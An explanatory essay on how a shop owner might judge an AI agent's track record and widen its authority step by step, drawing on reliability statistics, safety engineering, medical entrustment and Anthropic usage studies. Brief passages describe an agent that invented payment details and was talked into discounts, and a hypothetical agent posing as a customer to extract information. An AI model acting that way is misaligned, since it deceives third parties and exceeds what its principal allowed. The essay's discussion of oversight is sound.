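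Delegating only easy work breaks the condition about the task mix, and the owner may not notice. Suppose the owner glances at each request and handles the odd-looking ones personally. If one request in 20 looks odd, and the agent would get half of those wrong, its failure rate on all requests would be at least 1 in 40, even if it has never failed on the requests it was given. If the owner later stops checking because the record is so good, the odd requests go to the agent too, and the mix changes. To prevent this, the owner should log the requests they kept back.

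Outcomes are not independent when one misunderstanding affects many cases. If the 200 refunds came from 20 faulty products, with 10 nearly identical requests for each, the agent might get all 10 requests for a product right or all 10 wrong. The record would then contain only 20 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 14% instead of 1.5%.

Model updates violate the third condition. If the software supplier replaced the model after the 150th refund, only the last 50 refunds are direct evidence about the current agent. They give a failure rate with an upper bound of about 6% and an expected value of 1 in 52. A shop that handles 50 refunds a month and gets a new model every three months would never reach 250 clean refunds with one version.

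Discarding older evidence after every update seems too strict, since a new version usually shares much with the old one. Bishop and colleagues say that earlier safe operation can still count if there is convincing evidence that a change did not reduce safety. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work on such arguments for evolving vehicles, including cases where there is still little evidence from after the change. But Littlewood and Strigini note that even an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. The owner could rerun the old refunds on the new version with payments disabled. A new error would be a clear warning, but a rerun without errors would be little evidence of how the new version handles kinds of refund the shop has never had.

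### Operating history in safety engineering

Safety engineers face the same problem at much lower failure rates. Aviation rules require critical equipment to fail catastrophically less than once per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is not unreasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They then ask how anyone could show that software meets this requirement.

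They show that, for an observer with no prior beliefs, a system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. With the uniform prior, the chance that the next 200 refunds will all be correct is almost the same, at 50.1%. To have even odds of a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without a failure, engineers would need to have already seen the system run that long without one. Without that record, most of their confidence has to come from what they believed before testing.

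Littlewood and Strigini consider several sources for such beliefs, including the developer's record with earlier products, mathematical proofs, and the use of two independently written programs that check each other. Each helps, but not nearly enough. Two programs tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. The same would apply to a shop that used a second agent to check the first. Suppose each agent gets 1% of refunds wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on one refund in 10,000. But if all the errors fall on a difficult 2% of refunds, where each agent is independently wrong half the time, both are wrong on one refund in 200.

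Looking back on this work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that the limit on what anyone can prove depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. They reject the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit. They add that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the tests themselves matter more. The shop owner might replay 10,000 old refunds overnight, but would then depend on the answers on file being correct and the replay being realistic.

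Kalra and Paddock applied the rule of three to driverless cars. Human driving in the United States results in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, their developers would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse on those measures. A record long enough to be informative about frequent, minor failures can therefore provide almost no information about rare, severe ones.

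In a separate commentary, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) points out that 10,000 cars could cover the same 275 million miles in about six weeks. She calls widespread deployment the true test of safety and warns that overly strict standards might prevent it. But the public would bear the risk before the results came in. Similarly, a software supplier could collect data on 751 large refunds in a day from a thousand shops, although the shops' policies and customers would differ.

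Bishop and colleagues ask a more modest question. Instead of trying to prove a very low failure rate, they calculate how much further a system can operate before the chance of any failure exceeds an acceptable level. The calculation starts from the prior probability that the system has no dangerous faults at all. For everything else it assumes the worst case, in which a faulty system fails rarely enough to have probably survived so far, but often enough to be likely to fail soon. Applied to the shop's 200 clean refunds, their figures give the following:

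| Prior confidence that the agent has no fault on such refunds | Further refunds with a 95% chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 |
| 82% | 200 |
| 92% | 1,000 |

Past success thus supports a limited amount of further work, and that amount grows as the work succeeds. With 92% prior confidence, the amount is always five times what the agent has already done. But in this model a single failure removes all the accumulated confidence, because it shows that the agent isn't faultless.

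The method is designed for cases where even one failure would be unacceptable, but an owner weighing $20 savings against occasional losses cares about how many failures there will be. It also fits AI agents poorly, because Bishop and colleagues think a substantial chance of having no faults is plausible mainly for very simple systems, and less so for complex ones built on machine learning. They offer a version that requires a negligible failure rate instead of zero failures, which works for short periods of operation. Few owners could honestly claim 92% confidence in even a negligible failure rate before an agent has done any work. At 50% confidence, the 200 refunds support only 40 more.

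### Whether evidence standards depend on the cost of error

The threshold formula implies that the same evidence can be enough for a $50 refund and too little for a $5,000 one. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that how much evidence scientists need to accept a hypothesis also depends on how serious a mistake would be. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. We would demand far more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner concludes that scientists make ethical judgments as part of doing science. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

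Rudner discusses the objection that scientists need only state how probable a hypothesis is and can leave others to decide what to do about it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed this view in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). Rudner replies that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is right, and so still makes a value judgment.

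The owner can use an expected failure rate of 1 in 202 to make decisions without accepting that it is exactly correct. Based on that estimate, they would delegate the $50 refund and keep the $5,000 one, without having to declare the agent "reliable". But someone has to choose a prior and a reference class, and different choices produced estimates ranging from 1 in 110 to 1 in 402. An analyst can report several estimates and explain why they differ, but can't report every possible one.

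Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Heather Douglas and Torsten Wilholt, two of Rudner's best-known defenders, have not refuted Jeffrey's objection or a related one by Isaac Levi. Levi distinguishes deciding what to believe from deciding how to act, and holds that only the second requires value judgments. His distinction matches the one between trust and delegation. A larger sum at risk should make the owner slower to delegate, but it is not in itself a reason to expect more errors, unless the agent acts differently when more is at stake.

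In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. She argues that these scientists have to make value judgments for practical reasons, and appeals in part to the difference between private and public decisions. Dressel questions whether the argument defeats the ideal of value-free science in principle, as its supporters claim.

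Jeffrey's division of the problem works well for an owner who both gathers the evidence and bears the loss. It works less well for a supplier that labels its agent "approved for payments", because the supplier must choose one standard for customers whose losses differ. This is the kind of judgment Rudner describes. The supplier could leave more of that judgment to its customers by publishing success counts for each kind of task and model version, so that customers could apply their own thresholds.

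### Losses that are hard to estimate or undo

Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be that detonating the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. For a loss that large, the threshold formula requires a success rate so close to 100% that no track record could demonstrate it.

A supplier contract raises a smaller version of the problem. Suppose the agent saves the owner $400 of work, but a bad clause might cost $2,000, or tie the shop to a failing supplier and cost $200,000. Failures must be rarer than 1 in 6 with the smaller loss and 1 in 501 with the larger. By the expected-rate standard, the owner would need to see 5 clean contracts in the first case and 500 in the second. If the larger loss has a 10% chance, the average loss is $21,800 and the threshold is about 1 in 56, but more than 90% of that average comes from the larger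 loss. The result therefore depends mostly on a probability the owner has guessed, and a shop that signs two contracts a year won't build a long enough record to make up for the guess.

Averages also mislead when a loss is irreversible. For a shop with $6,000 in the bank, losing $5,000 at once is worse than losing $50 a hundred times over several years, although the formula treats them the same. If each task carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss that would close the shop, the shop has a 63% chance of closing within 1,000 tasks, and the owner can't make up that loss on later work. The formula also leaves out the value of waiting, because it only compares delegating now with doing the task by hand. An owner who waits for more evidence can still delegate next month, but no one can recall customer data once the agent has sent it to a stranger. The calculation should also include the customers'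 losses, even if the shop never has to pay for them.

For severe losses, doubts about a risk estimate can matter more than the estimate itself. In an example from Strigini's workshop slides (2025), a safety analysis puts the chance of an accident at one in 10 million, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is one in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 1,000, almost all of it due to the possible error in the analysis. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments for High Dependability*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly assessments made before operation can go wrong.

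Littlewood and Strigini suggest arranging the work so that no one has to depend on nearly perfect software. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety systems had to provide the rest of the protection.

The shop can do something similar by making its payments reversible. Suppose the owner holds each $5,000 refund for a day and spends $5 of labor on a check that catches nine in ten wrong payments. The average loss from a failure falls to $500 and the gain from a success falls to $15. Failures now only need to be rarer than about 1 in 34, and the existing record of 200 clean refunds meets that threshold by both standards. The calculation holds only if the owner keeps catching nine in ten errors, which may be difficult after months of finding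 nothing wrong.

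## Widening an agent's authority step by step

The owner can have the agent work on real disputes while a person still controls the outcome, and give it more authority as the results come in. That way, they don't have to infer from standard refunds how it would settle a contradictory dispute. Hospitals have a well-developed version of this approach, because every doctor must at some point treat a patient unsupervised for the first time.

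### How hospitals entrust work to trainees

According to *Developing a Competency-Based Learning and Assessment System for Residency Training*, Olle ten Cate proposed the entrustable professional activity (EPA) in 2005. An EPA is a professional task, such as taking a patient's history, that trainees may do unsupervised once they are competent enough. The older practice was to score trainees on broad qualities such as professionalism or medical knowledge. Ten Cate explains in *Entrustment as Assessment* that those scores often don't translate into a judgment about whether to let someone work alone. An owner who asks whether the agent is "good at customer service" has the same problem. Ten Cate also recommends basing high-stakes decisions on several sources of evidence, such as short observations, feedback and tests.

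A full entrustable professional activity specifies more than the task. *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation* describes one for occupational therapy in eight parts, including the limits of the activity, the risks if the trainee fails, the evidence supervisors will use, the level of supervision and an expiration date. An agent's authority needs an expiration date too, because a model update can make old evidence less relevant.

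The scale for Taiwanese radiation technologists in *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* has finely graded levels of supervision. Trainees first observe, then work alongside a supervisor, then work with one standing by. Under indirect supervision, the supervisor checks everything at first, later only key items, and finally key items only if needed. After that, trainees work independently and eventually teach.

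A trainee's level for an activity doesn't always determine how much supervision a particular case needs. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a student taking a history from a 29-year-old with a cough. If the patient were 49 and also had chest pain, the supervisor would have to reconsider how closely to watch. According to the paper, supervisors often make such decisions implicitly, guided by the clinic's workload.

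The levels also reflect skill only roughly. In *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance*, the highest and lowest levels mostly matched supervisors' ratings of students' skill, but the middle levels did not. Of the students whose written notes had to be double-checked in full, 41% were rated advanced or close to it. About 70% of all decisions fell into two of these middle levels. *Ward rounds in internal medicine* reports that there is no known gold standard for when a supervisor can entrust a task to a trainee. The owner can therefore learn from hospitals how to organize the decision, but not how many successes to require.

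Gradual training can also stop just before the most important step. *Barriers to achieving graduated responsibility* surveyed training programs for pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples. Residents reached the loosest level of supervision for drafting diagnoses in almost all of the programs, but for issuing a final report in none of them. So a new pathologist may have drafted many diagnoses without ever being the last person to check one.

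### Applying the scheme to AI

Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, in *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, proposed using entrustment to guide the use of AI in training health professionals. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, developed the idea by assigning levels to particular functions rather than to a tool as a whole. They order the levels by how much harm an unreviewed error would do, not by technical sophistication. The levels range from clerical help at the bottom to informing decisions about a student's progress at the top. They exclude some functions, such as grading without human review.

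That ordering would suit the shop, because the owner can more easily estimate what a wrong payment would cost than how hard a dispute is for the agent. But the ordering only determines how much evidence each function needs, and an agent that does well at one level may still fail at the next.

Patil and colleagues also explain where the comparison with trainees fails. Unlike an AI system, trainees learn from a supervisor's corrections and are accountable for what they do. An AI system may also get worse without warning after an update. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) concludes that people should start by limiting an AI system's authority, because it can't lose a career or reputation the way a person can.

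The software around an agent can make up for some of the missing learning. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) describe software from their company, Pheo, that stores each human correction and supplies it to the model in later cases. The agent has a separate level of authority for each skill. It first observes, then writes drafts in isolation, then writes drafts that take effect once a person approves them, and finally acts alone under monitoring. To move up a level, it needs a low share of corrected outputs in the latest batch, and a lower share than three batches earlier. A person must also authorize the promotion, but demotion is automatic.

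Taken literally, this rule would never promote the refund agent, because if the agent had no corrections three batches ago, its correction rate can't have fallen since. Requiring improvement makes sense for a beginner but not for a system that starts out competent, and dropping that requirement would fix the problem. The rule is also untested. Weber and Taneja's pilot had an AI model score answers to 40 to 60 prompts per condition, which doesn't show whether promoted agents go on to work reliably.

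### Four stages for a disputed refund

The shop's contradictory disputes involve about $40 each. Based on the earlier figures, delegating them pays if the agent gets fewer than one in five wrong, and 14 cases without an error would show this with 95% confidence. The owner could collect this evidence in four stages.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the owner learns | Condition for moving up |
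|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel work | Decides each dispute separately from the owner, whose decision counts | Where the two disagree, and why | 14 disputes without an agent error |
| Drafts | Prepares the payment and the message to the customer for approval | Whether it carries out its decisions properly | 14 drafts without an error, and a reviewer who is still checking |
| Capped payments | Pays up to $50 per dispute and $100 a week, with each payment held for a day | How it acts without approval | 14 payments or refusals without an error |
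| Later review | Pays at once within the same caps | Whether its performance lasts | None; authority expires at the next model update |

During parallel work, neither the owner nor the agent should see the other's answer first. Even then, a disagreement may be the owner's mistake. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of disputes. The owner is wrong in half of the remaining 18%, so the owner has to investigate each disagreement. The comparison can't reveal the 1% of disputes in which both are wrong.

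The drafts stage adds evidence about execution, since an agent can make the right decision and still enter the wrong amount. But approving drafts is dull work. Weber and Taneja warn that a low correction rate may mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, and they recommend planting occasional errors to find out. An employee could do this for the owner. The agent's error rate is then roughly

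share of drafts corrected / share of planted errors caught

If the owner corrects 5% of drafts but catches only half of the planted errors, about 10% of the agent's drafts probably contain errors. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

Payments need a weekly cap as well as a cap on each payment, because 100 wrong payments of $50 cost as much as one wrong payment of $5,000. Wheeler and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI agent ran a small store for a month. The agent invented payment details, priced items below cost and let people talk it into unjustified discounts. A minimum price, a fixed payment account and a ceiling on discounts would have limited all three problems, even if nobody had predicted them exactly.

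Complaints are a poor way to find errors at this stage. Customers will probably write in if the agent wrongly declines a refund, but probably not if it pays them money they weren't owed. The owner therefore has to review payments that nobody has questioned.

Reviewing a small random sample is enough for standard refunds, but not for rare disputes. If the agent gets one dispute in ten wrong and the owner reviews a quarter of them, the owner will find the first error after 40 disputes on average. At one dispute a week, that takes about nine months. The owner should review every dispute until they become much more frequent.

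### Moving up and back

At one dispute a week, each of the first three stages takes 14 weeks. The owner can shorten the parallel stage to an evening by using old disputes whose true outcome is known, though this makes the test somewhat less realistic.

If the agent makes one error, the owner can extend the trial from 14 cases to 22, and after a second error, to 30. An agent that gets one dispute in five wrong would pass each of these tests, taken separately, less than 5% of the time. But it would pass about 9% of the time if the owner kept extending the trial until the agent passed one of them. The owner should therefore decide beforehand how many extensions to allow.

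The owner could count errors in batches of ten disputes and return the agent to drafts as soon as it makes a second error in a batch. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time would trigger this rule in about 9% of batches, and one that is wrong 30% of the time in 85%. Once returned to drafts, the agent would have to earn promotion again on new cases.

An unauthorized action calls for a stricter rule. If the agent poses as the customer to get information from the courier, the owner should withdraw its email access at once, even if it then settles the dispute correctly. Tomašev and colleagues recommend automatic "circuit breakers" that cut off an agent's access across the whole delegation chain when monitoring flags suspicious behavior. They also warn that overly sensitive rules can leave agents passing a task back and forth, and suggest waiting periods to prevent this.

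After a model update, the agent should lose its authority to pay disputes until it has passed the old disputes again. If there is only one dispute a week and updates are frequent, the agent might spend most of its time limited to drafting.

The owner should also keep a separate record for each kind of task. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing a single reputation score with a portfolio of credentials, each for a specific skill. The 200 small refunds would then help the agent earn more authority over standard refunds, but not over disputes.

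### Dividing up the supplier contract

Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule they call contract-first decomposition, where the contract is the agreement between delegator and agent. The delegator divides a task until someone can check the result of each part. For risky work, the agent gets only the access it needs, and only until the task ends. If part of the work fails, the delegator can automatically reassign it when the effects are reversible, but must stop or call in a person when a critical failure can't be undone. The researchers have not tested this design in use.

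The owner could divide the work on the supplier contract into listing the terms, comparing total prices including freight, drafting a counteroffer, sending it and accepting the final terms. The agent might already list terms on its own while its counteroffers still need approval. *Curated Collections for Clinician Educators* describes how medical programs connect such activities with a table of the skills each one requires. A similar table would show the owner that comparing prices and judging contradictory disputes both require using one document to reinterpret another, so an error in one task is a reason to check the other.

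Dividing a task can also hide mistakes that involve several parts. If the supplier's draft has no clause on late delivery, the agent can list all the draft's terms correctly, and every later step can be sound given that list. The contract can still lack the clause, so someone has to review the whole contract.

The owner may never let the agent accept the terms, because the shop signs too few contracts to build a record. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, and describes five roles for the user, from operating the agent to only observing it. An owner who still approves every contract can benefit from a very capable agent. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) allows only limited direct action under continued supervision, even at its highest level.

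### How people widen authority in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows what users do without such rules. It covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks for approval before each action. Users can turn on full auto-approval instead. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one continuous stretch of its work), and this rose to around 9% among more experienced users.

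Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check actions beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some people may just be changing a default they dislike. Software is unusually easy to test, so the pattern may not hold for legal or financial work.

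Anthropic found that people were involved in 87% of the actions its business customers' agents took on the simplest tasks, but 67% on highly complex ones. A staged scheme, by contrast, would usually require more supervision on complex tasks, at least at first. To explain the difference, Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users.

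### Learning or habit

The rise from 20% to 40% doesn't show that individual users changed. The data include only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged at least about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start. Researchers would have to follow the same users over time to rule this out.

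Interruptions could also rise without anyone getting better at supervising. In a hypothetical example, users at every level of experience interrupt in 1% of turns when approving each action and in 21% when auto-approval is on. If all sessions have the same number of turns, an increase in auto-approval from 20% to 40% of sessions raises the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9%. Separate figures for each mode would show whether something similar is happening.

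Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. In 32% of interruptions they supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone.

Learning and habit should be easiest to tell apart when tasks are separated by how hard they are for the agent. The table shows invented auto-approval rates for users who do equal numbers of two kinds of task.

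| Users | Tasks the agent does reliably | Tasks it often gets wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Experienced, after learning where it works | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Experienced, out of habit | 40% | 40% | 40% |

To tell the last two rows apart, researchers need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on what the user did. They could have the agent repeat a sample of tasks several times without help and record how often it succeeds. They would also need to know which finished work contained errors, and whether users had stepped in before those errors took effect.

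Approval figures have the same gap. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. But careful users would also accept 93% if only 7% of requests were bad. The more useful figure is the share of bad requests that users reject. Asking less often might help people stay attentive. Anthropic's autonomy study classed only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, so asking for approval only for those would mean about one request per 125 actions. However, an AI model classified each action separately, and a series of reversible actions could still add up to lasting damage.

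A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), provides some evidence that people who give the agent more freedom understand the task better. It covers about 400,000 sessions, and an AI model rated how well the user in each seemed to understand the task. A novice's instruction typically led to about five agent actions, and an expert's led to about 12. After adjusting for the kind and value of the work, 15% of novice sessions showed firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions at intermediate level or above.

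This suggests that long unsupervised runs often reflect users' knowledge of the subject rather than carelessness. It doesn't show that users learn an agent's limits through practice, because someone can be an expert in accounting on their first day with the agent. The expertise rating also depended partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went well could make the user look more expert. Judging by freelance prices, the average task became 27% more valuable over the seven months, but a task's price doesn't measure how difficult it is for the agent.

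The finding supports giving the shop's agent more freedom in work the owner knows well enough to notice mistakes. The owner probably knows far more about returns than about contract law.

### Teaching people where an agent fails

Telling users where an agent tends to fail could help them learn its limits faster, but a general warning may do little. Pochampally and colleagues cite a study by Virk and Liu in which non-programmers often missed critical flaws in AI-generated code analyses, even after an explicit warning that the AI made mistakes. Earlier research reviewed by Wheeler and colleagues found that explanations can make people rely more on an AI system without making their joint decisions more accurate. Interfaces that prompt people to think for themselves reduced this over-reliance, but people found them less convenient. Parallel work also reduces over-reliance and is also less convenient.

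A more specific lesson might work better, such as "the agent overlooks emails that change the meaning of a price list." The disagreements from the parallel stage would provide examples. To test such a lesson, researchers could show one group of users cases from the agent's weak area and another group the same number of randomly chosen cases, then have both groups supervise the agent on new work. The lesson succeeds if the first group catches more errors without rejecting more good work, since a lesson that only made people suspicious would lead them to do more of both. The lesson would also need updating with each new model.

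### Gaps between the stages

Stages ordered by how hard people find the tasks may not be in order of difficulty for the agent. Later stages should therefore include some checks on simple cases, and an agent promoted in one class of task shouldn't automatically be promoted in a class that seems easier.

Each stage also removes a safeguard that was present when the owner collected the evidence. Suppose the agent gets 10% of drafts wrong and the owner catches 90% of these errors. Customers then see mistakes in only 1% of disputes. If the owner judges by that figure and stops reviewing drafts, customers will see mistakes in 10% of disputes, even though the agent has not become worse. The owner should record the agent's answers before correcting them.

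The gap is larger when actions at the next stage can't be undone. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), agents at the middle of five levels act under supervision, and people can interrupt them and reverse their actions. These protections largely disappear at the higher levels, so designers have to prevent errors. A clean record of reversible payments doesn't show how the agent would behave if it knew its payments were final. The owner can avoid this gap by keeping the one-day hold on payments permanently.

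### The cost of caution

Waiting to delegate can lose the owner money. If the agent gets 5% of the $40 disputes wrong, delegating one is worth $7.50 on average, so an owner who waits through 28 disputes in the first two stages gives up about $210, not counting any time the drafts save. If the agent gets half of them wrong, waiting avoids a loss of about $420. With only these two possibilities, waiting is worthwhile on average only if the owner thinks the chance of the 50% error rate is more than one in three.

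For disputes this small, many owners would do better to test the agent on old cases and then go straight to capped payments. A bad agent would soon make a second error and return to drafts, which limits the loss further. Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest that for short, predictable tasks with little at stake, elaborate delegation procedures may not be worth the overhead. Full staging makes more sense when losses could be large or irreversible. It is also faster for businesses with many cases, since a company with 1,000 disputes a week could collect its first 14 within hours.

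Anthropic argues in its autonomy study that people already hold agents back too much, and calls the unused capacity a "deployment overhang". It notes that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a human nearly five hours, while only 0.1% of Claude Code turns run longer than about 42 minutes. It acknowledges that human working time and agent running time aren't directly comparable. A 50% success rate is also a reason to keep supervising. Anthropic has better evidence from its own staff. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Those users know the product unusually well, though, and an AI model judged which sessions had succeeded.
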